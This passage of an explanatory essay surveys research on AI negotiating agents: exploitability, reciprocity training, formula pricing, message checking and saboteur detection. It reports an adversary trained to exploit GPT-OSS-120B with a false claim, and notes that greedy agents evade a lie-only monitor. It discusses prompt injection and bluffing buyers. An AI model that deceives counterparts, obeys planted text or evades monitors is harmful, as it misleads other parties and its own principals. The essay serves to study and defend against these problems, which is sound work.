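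In one comparison, half the agents were reportedly told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative half reportedly accepted lower-ranked books about twice as often. If so, this is fairly direct evidence that cooperativeness makes an agent exploitable, since the cooperative agents' principals ended up with books they wanted less.

But the effect was small. Ruthlessness reportedly improved results by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a stronger model. Anthropic likewise concludes that the model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. Aggressive instructions had shown no clear benefit in Project Deal either.

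A doubled rate and a 0.02 difference are compatible. If ruthless agents accepted a lower-ranked book in 10 per cent of cases and cooperative ones in 20 per cent, and each such book cost the principal 0.2 on the scale, the average difference would be exactly 0.02. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

Exploitation may not account for all of that 0.02. An agent instructed to make sure everyone gets a book may take its principal's third choice so that a colleague isn't left without one. That agent has followed its instructions, and its principal's small loss may have benefited the colleague rather than a ruthless trader. To show exploitation, the researchers would have to find that ruthless agents got better books because cooperative agents gave way to them.

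Misunderstanding the principal seems to have been a bigger problem than bargaining too softly. After the chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mainly to what the agents didn't know about their principals rather than how they traded. An agent that wrongly believes its principal prefers thrillers can bargain hard and still give away the book its principal would rather have.

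A ruthless agent may also have fewer opportunities to exploit others in a market for books than in a price negotiation, because books can't usefully be divided, so it can't push for slightly more the way a seller can ask for another dollar.

Neither Project Swap's comparison of instructions nor the MIT competition can settle whether helpfulness training makes models concede. A Claude agent told to be ruthless has had the same helpfulness training as one told to be considerate, so if that training makes models concede, both have the weakness and comparing them would not reveal it. The two experiments also measure average results against varied opponents, which does not test exploitability.

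### When lost deals cancel the gain

A hard bargainer can lose many deals and still come out ahead. In the price example, a seller who always settles at $80 gains $20 each time. A seller who gets $98.75 gains $38.75 per sale, and so earns more overall if they close more than about 52 per cent of their negotiations. The stubborn seller that Liu and colleagues tested took 98.4 per cent of the surplus from GPT-5.4 in completed deals, compared with 56.2 per cent for an ordinary seller. It would come out ahead if it closed more than about 57 deals for every 100 that the ordinary seller closed.

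Insults brought a net gain against GPT-5.4 but not against GPT-4, where failed talks cancelled the gain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the statistical agents earned the highest surplus with aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected those proposals. A rejection does less harm when the player can make another proposal than when it ends the talks.

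Hard bargaining works best against an opponent that won't walk away. In the furniture scenarios, the MIT agents had a stated alternative, such as a used-furniture store that would buy or sell the same item at a known price. More than a third of the finalists' designers also reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and may have told their agents when to walk away. By contrast, nearly all the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ended in agreement. In a market where so few negotiations fail, a warm manner can prevent almost no failures, but any cost it has per deal would remain.

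Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes a related caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers. Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. An agent that prefers any deal to none behaves as if its alternatives were poor even when its principal has good ones.

### Dealing with the same opponent again

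When customers buy repeatedly, a seller that bargains hard can lose fewer of them before it earns less than a more moderate seller. Suppose a seller who charges $80 has a 10 per cent chance of losing the customer after each sale. It makes ten sales on average and gains $200 in total. A seller who charges $98.75 needs just over five sales to gain as much, so it earns less if its chance of losing the customer exceeds about 19 per cent. A chance that high seems likely, because the customer gains only $1.25 from each purchase and has little reason to come back.

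This fits what Maaravi and colleagues found about anchoring tactics in repeated dealings between people. The MIT competition provides no such evidence, because its agents did not remember earlier deals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that memory could strengthen the effect of warmth or change it. For example, the opponents of Inject+Voss might have refused to deal with it again if they had remembered it.

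Repeated negotiations protect a customer only if someone notices the bad terms, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal apparently did not. Repetition can also help the exploiter. If the customer's agent starts each month with no record of past deals while the seller keeps every transcript, the seller can learn that this buyer always raises its offer, and ask a higher opening price next time.

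## How to make a cooperative negotiator hard to exploit

The buyer that paid $98.75 kept conceding to a seller that barely moved. It could have avoided most of that loss, and still been cooperative, by conceding only when the seller did and otherwise holding its offer or walking away. This strategy is called conditional cooperation, and tit for tat is an example of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Matching the seller's concessions

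In that negotiation, the buyer opened at $65 and closed a fifth of the gap each round, while the seller opened at $110 and closed a fifteenth. A buyer that copies the seller's rate instead settles halfway between the openings, at $87.50. (This ignores the short delay before the buyer can see how fast the seller moves.)

| Buyer's rule | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a fifth of the gap each round | $98.75 | $1.25 |
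| Copies the seller's rate | $87.50 | $12.50 |
| Copies the rate, but only once the seller reaches $100 | $82.50 | $17.50 |
| Opens at $50, then copies the rate | $80.00 | $20.00 |

A buyer that copies the seller's concession rate recovers $11.25 of its $18.75 shortfall from an equal split. The other $7.50 comes from the seller's high opening offer, which copying the rate doesn't correct.

A seller can exploit a buyer that matches its concessions by opening even higher. If the seller opens at $150 and drops to $110, it has given up nothing, because the buyer would never have paid more than $100. A buyer that matched the $40 drop would go from $65 to $105, which is above its own limit. A safer buyer ignores concessions above its limit and starts matching only once the seller reaches $100, although an observant seller could work out the limit from when the buyer starts to move. Against a seller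 that opens at $110, the buyer can recover the whole loss by opening at $50, which is as far below $80 as $110 is above it, but it then needs a reason to aim for $80 that doesn't come from the seller.

Matching also takes time. The original pair came within a dollar of each other after 13 rounds, while a pair in which both sides move at the seller's pace needs 27. If the talks must end after ten rounds, the slower pair is still almost $11 apart.

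### When each side waits for the other

Two conditional cooperators can fail to reach a deal that both of them want. Suppose the seller opens at $110, the buyer opens at $50, and each concedes only after the other has. Neither moves, so each loses the $20 it would have gained from a deal at $80. One unconditional concession can end the deadlock. If the seller drops $5 and each side then matches the other's last move, they reach $80 after six concessions each.

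This works only if the matching is exact. If each side concedes 90 per cent of what the other just conceded, the concessions shrink from $5 to $4.50 to $4.05 and so on, and total at most $50. The openings were $60 apart, so the talks stall with the seller at about $83.70 and the buyer at about $73.70, even though both sides would gain from a deal at either price. With openings of $95 and $65, the same agents would have had only $30 to cover and would have reached a deal.

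One remedy is to concede occasionally even when the opponent barely does. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested such a rule, "generous tit for tat", in simulated talks between a freight broker, who buys transport, and the carriers who provide it. The broker matches the carrier's concessions in dollars. When the carrier almost stops conceding, the broker has a 30 per cent chance in each round of giving up 15 per cent of its remaining room to concede.

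The tit-for-tat broker reached a deal every time with cooperative carriers and with carriers that also played tit for tat. It closed 26.1 per cent of its negotiations with hardliners, the highest rate of the five rules compared. But it closed only 6.5 per cent with anchoring carriers, which open near the top of the range, make one large drop and then concede 2 per cent a round. A broker that conceded early regardless of the carrier closed 50.8 per cent of its negotiations with anchoring carriers, though it saved less overall.

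The 6.5 per cent probably overstates the long-run cost of conditional cooperation. The carriers followed fixed scripts, so an anchoring carrier that lost 93 deals in a hundred could not learn to open lower, as a real carrier might.

The buyer also needs a rule for final offers. If it accepts any final offer below $100, a seller who knows this will ask for $99. If it refuses everything above $80, it loses deals that would still benefit it. A compromise is to accept a final price p above $80 with probability 20/(p − 60). A seller who asks for $98.75 then succeeds about 52 per cent of the time and expects to gain $20, the same as it would earn by asking for $80. With a slightly lower probability, the seller expects to earn less from the extreme price than from asking for $80. This requires the buyer to estimate the seller's cost and be willing to refuse a small gain.

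All these rules defend against the hard bargainer, but they do little about a false invoice or an injected instruction. Against a saboteur, they only limit how much the buyer concedes before the talks fail.

### Why training on an agent's own payoff removes cooperation

Telling a model to reciprocate is the easiest way to get a conditional cooperator, but it isn't reliable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted models to follow strategies like tit for tat. The models reciprocated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in two games about dividing goods, so the researchers trained models to reciprocate.

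They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error:

1. The model plays many games against a copy of itself.
2. For each move, the software calculates an advantage, which is how much more the player went on to earn than it did on average in games with the same starting conditions.
3. The software adjusts the model so that moves with a positive advantage become more likely and moves with a negative one less likely.

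In this training, each player's advantage depends only on its own payoff. The training ended in greedy play in all three games, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned more than greedy players do, but they lost that lead during training.

The game closest to bargaining is Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously request a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both then see the hands and requests, so they discover any lie before the next round.

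If the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, it earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, so each averages 50 points a round over time. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. The models trained on their own payoffs ended at exactly 27.5. They told each other their hands truthfully and then both asked for everything, so a monitor that checked only for lies would not have flagged them.

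Training both players on the sum of their payoffs makes them easy to exploit. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which scored 50.6.

### Training that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes into account that the opponent also learns and tends to repeat what pays. It changes how strongly training reinforces a move. Instead of the player's own advantage alone, the weight is

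own advantage now + β × (opponent's advantage now) × (sum of own past advantages),

where β sets the importance of the added term and recent rounds count for more than old ones.

If a generous move loses the player 1 point and gains the opponent 3, ordinary training gives the move a weight of −1 and discourages it. With β set to 1, the weight also depends on how earlier rounds went for the player. If they went well and the player's past advantages sum to 2, the weight becomes −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training encourages the move. If they went badly and the sum is −2, the weight is −7, and training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary training does. The model therefore learns, without a hand-written rule, to be generous after good treatment and to withhold generosity after bad.

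These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split, from eight training runs of a small Qwen model:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy opponent, the reciprocating agent scored about one point less than it would have by playing greedily, while the unconditional cooperator scored ten points less. When paired with a copy of itself, the reciprocating agent got most of the gain from cooperation. It also earned more than the cooperators it met, so it is not entirely fair to partners that never retaliate.

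The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Piche and colleagues froze an agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new opponent to earn as much as possible from it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, the opponent found a profitable strategy after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. Against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new opponents found no strategy more profitable than cooperating.

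This defence works against both hard bargainers and liars, provided that the lies are discovered and the parties meet again. In a one-off sale neither condition holds, so the agent cannot respond in a later round. The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. The developer also needs to know both sides' payoffs during training, though not afterwards.

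The result also depended on two supporting techniques. The agent became greedy in one of the goods-dividing games when it didn't practice against older versions of itself, and it learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split when training didn't compare games that shared the same starting conditions. A firm that copied only the formula might therefore not get the same result.

### Training a buyer for profit

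Liu and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with the trained buyer that kept 13.3 per cent of the surplus against a stubborn seller. They rewarded it only for its own gain, in single sales against a seller that did not learn. If a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was its share of the surplus. It scored zero if the talks failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget. In the price example, buying at $70 would score 0.75 and buying at $98.75 0.03.

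The buyer's behaviour changed in four stages:

1. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open far below its budget instead of close to it.
2. From round 12 to 20, its offers became so low that sellers walked away, and it reached fewer deals than at any other point.
3. From round 20 to 30, it raised its openings a little and the deals returned.
4. From round 30 to 60, it lowered its openings again, but this time it still closed about 90 per cent of feasible deals.

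Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. They didn't separate the effect of wording from that of the offers, so better-timed concessions might explain it just as well. In one transcript, a buyer with a budget of $56 opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, bluffed that it could "go no higher", and got the item for $30.

| Seller | Trained buyer's share in completed deals | GPT-5.4 buyer's share |
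|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 43.8% |
| Begging | 69.9% | 41.9% |
| Insulting | 50.1% | 13.9% |
| Stubborn | 13.3% | 1.6% |

Training the buyer on money made it much less responsive to pleading and abuse, and almost eliminated offers above budget, which fell from 10.35 per cent of negotiations to 0.10. The clearest drawback was that it closed fewer deals when the seller was GPT-5.4, completing 75.0 per cent of feasible deals compared with 91.4 per cent for a GPT-5.4 buyer. Liu and colleagues report the trained buyer's share of the surplus as 0.408 both per negotiation and per completed deal, which can't be right if a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.408 is the figure per completed deal, the trained buyer averaged about 31 per cent of the surplus with failures counted as zero, still well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's 18.

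This buyer resists anchoring largely by anchoring first, which makes it hard to exploit but no longer cooperative. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that if everyone trained this way, with sellers learning to open at $150 as buyers learned to open at $10, both could spend a long time in the deadlock of the second stage. Liu and colleagues trained only one side, so their results can't rule this out.

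### Letting a formula set the price

A developer can also leave the model as it is and take the pricing decision away from it. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues propose, a formula calculates every offer and the language model only puts it into words. In round t of T, the broker offers

start + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − start).

If β is 1, the broker's offer rises in equal steps. The broker concedes late if β is below 1 and early if β is above 1. The system sets β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the starting price and the target, so the broker holds out longer when there is more to gain.

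A buyer that starts at $65 with a target of $80 has a gap of about 23 per cent, so β is 0.13. In a ten-round negotiation, it offers $65.07 in the fifth round, $71.67 in the ninth and $80 in the tenth. Begging, insults and invented rival offers can't change those numbers. But the slow seller who opened at $110 would still be asking about $89 at the end, so the talks would fail even though the buyer could have gained $11 at that price.

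Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that chose its own offers. Both faced the same scripted carriers.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed, all carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Deals closed, anchoring carriers | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Share of the price range saved, completed deals | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

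If failed talks count as zero savings, both brokers save an average of about 44 per cent of the price range, so the formula brought no extra profit in this test. It did make the broker's offers more consistent. The language model often withdrew a better offer it had already made, which the other side may see as bad faith. With the formula, the broker stays at its last offer even when market data lower the target during the talks.

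All the loads in the study were synthetic, and scripted carriers were tougher than carriers run by a language model. In the anchoring role, the formula closed 24.4 per cent of its deals with scripted carriers and 63.0 per cent with language-model carriers.

The formula is useful mainly against manipulators. Nguyen and colleagues describe the separation as a structural defence against prompt injection, because the pricing software never reads the carrier's messages. That reasoning is sound within limits, but they did not test the system against attacks. The formula still needs the carrier's asking price as an input. If a language model extracts that price from a message, an attacker could try to make it extract the wrong number. A form with a separate field for the price would be safer.

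### Setting a target before the first offer arrives

The freight broker's target comes from a pricing model, not from the carrier's opening offer. A buyer's agent in the price example could likewise look up comparable sales and write down $80 before reading the seller's $110, so that the opening offer can't distort its target. The target also gives the agent something to aim for other than its spending limit, which untrained buyers tend to treat as a goal.

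No one has directly tested how much recording a target first helps. The language model in the freight comparison received the same target as the formula, so we can't tell how it would have negotiated without one. A researcher could test this by having half the agents record a target first, randomly varying the seller's opening offer, and comparing how much the first counteroffer shifts with that offer in each group.

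The target can be wrong. An agent that never revises it ignores any real information in the seller's opening offer and loses some deals with sellers who can't go as low as $80. A sensible compromise is to revise the target only on evidence the seller can't easily invent, such as published prices or a rival's quote. This protects against extreme openings and false claims about cost, but it doesn't stop an agent that knows the right price from conceding anyway.

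### Checking messages against rules

Albayaydh and Zhao propose putting a program between the two agents that inspects each message before delivering it. The program sends back messages that break the rules, such as an offer that refers to a deadline that has passed. If an offer is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it but flags it, since the change may signal confusion.

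They tested the program on dividing two goods that the agents value differently, with two Llama models and 30 negotiations per version. An even split of both goods captures 75 per cent of the possible value.

| Model | Version | Deals reached | Average value captured in deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
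| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed types with checking | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed types with checking | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The benefit to agreement is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed. Checking made results more uniform but hardly raised the average, and the smaller model did little better than an even split in any version.

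Their auction experiment shows the limits of a good protocol more clearly. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Under that rule an agent can't gain by misstating its value, because its own bid never sets the price it pays. With both models, the agent who valued the item most always won. That agent bid exactly 90 all 30 times with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 75 was enough to win here, but it would have lost to a rival's bid of 80, even though the item was worth more than that to the agent.

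No agent in these experiments was hostile, but fixed message types should still limit a manipulator, because a message that can contain only a number can't contain an injected instruction. A check on the principal's side could also block any purchase above $100, which would cap the damage from any opponent. Neither measure would stop a hard bargainer from getting $99. Restricting messages also makes it harder for agents to discover useful differences in their priorities, such as when one cares about delivery and the other about the warranty.

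### Remembering who blocks agreement

A saboteur is hard to recognise in a single negotiation, because it can pass for a demanding but honest party. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents 20 negotiations to find one. Their system, TASMAN, has five parties negotiate a project with five open issues. A proposal needs four of the five votes, so the four honest parties can outvote the saboteur if they agree. Each negotiation had at least one deal that met all their minimum terms.

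After every game, each agent updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and kept no other memory of earlier games. By the fifth game, honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method.

This knowledge did not reliably lead to more deals. The table shows agreement rates when agents chose their own criteria for trust. Some agents saw only the scores, while others also received an explanation of how to use them when proposing and voting.

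| Model and honest parties | No scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Scores alone produced no statistically significant gains. Guidance helped Grok a lot and Gemini much less. Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the unguided agents had enough information but failed to use it. Guidance produced no significant gain when the scores were uninformative, either all equal or random.

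The agents' private reasoning suggests that many talks failed because one honest hard bargainer rejected a good proposal along with the saboteur. That agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never noticed that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was sure to vote no. Guided Grok agents more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking, and settled with the parties they trusted.

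Trust scores can also penalise the wrong party. With one scoring method, Gemini agents ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10 per cent of comparisons, and most of the proposals they treated with low trust came from honest hard bargainers. The remedy also depends on having several parties, because a buyer facing a single seller can't outvote it and can only use a low score as a reason to leave sooner. The experiment didn't include a saboteur that behaved well for ten games to build trust before an important one.

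Some models hardly needed the help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of games with no trust scores at all.

### Mandates, questions and suspicion

Some of the remaining choices belong to principals, developers and perhaps lawmakers. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the company is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic declined to comment and the report relies on unnamed sources, so these are ideas under discussion, not a policy.

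The user could sign a document stating what the agent may do and which rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same report, compares this document to a power of attorney. A buyer's version might authorise the purchase of one item, for at most $100, with no false statements of fact. The document's most obvious use is against manipulation, because an instruction planted in a seller's message would lack the user's signature. That helps only if software outside the model enforces the signed limits, since a model that obeys planted text may also ignore a missing signature. The document could also harm the buyer if the seller's agent sees the $100 limit, so any part shown to the other side should leave it out.

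A mandate can't cover everything, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask its user. Anthropic's agents in Project Deal never asked. The buyer's agent could close deals up to $80 on its own and ask about anything between $80 and $100. The user would then see the hard bargainer's price of $98.75 and might prefer to look for another seller. But asking takes time, and an opponent can exploit that with an offer that expires in a minute. Users who get too many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

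Anthropic's researchers have suggested another safeguard, according to Realtid. They point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An exam for negotiating agents should include opponents trained to exploit them.

The company is also considering how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", in the words of Realtid's source. The right level of wariness depends on how common lies are. In the earlier example, a buyer that believes the seller's claimed cost of $85 gains $7.50, whether or not the claim is true. A buyer that doubts the claim and offers $80 gains $20 if the seller's real cost is $60, but nothing if the claim is true, because the seller has to refuse. Believing the claim is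 therefore more profitable only if more than 62.5 per cent of such claims are true.

If half of the sellers' claims about their costs are true, the buyer gains by distrusting them, but every honest seller with a cost of $85 loses a sale that would have created $15 of gains. An invoice that the buyer's agent could verify would save those sales, minus the cost of checking it.
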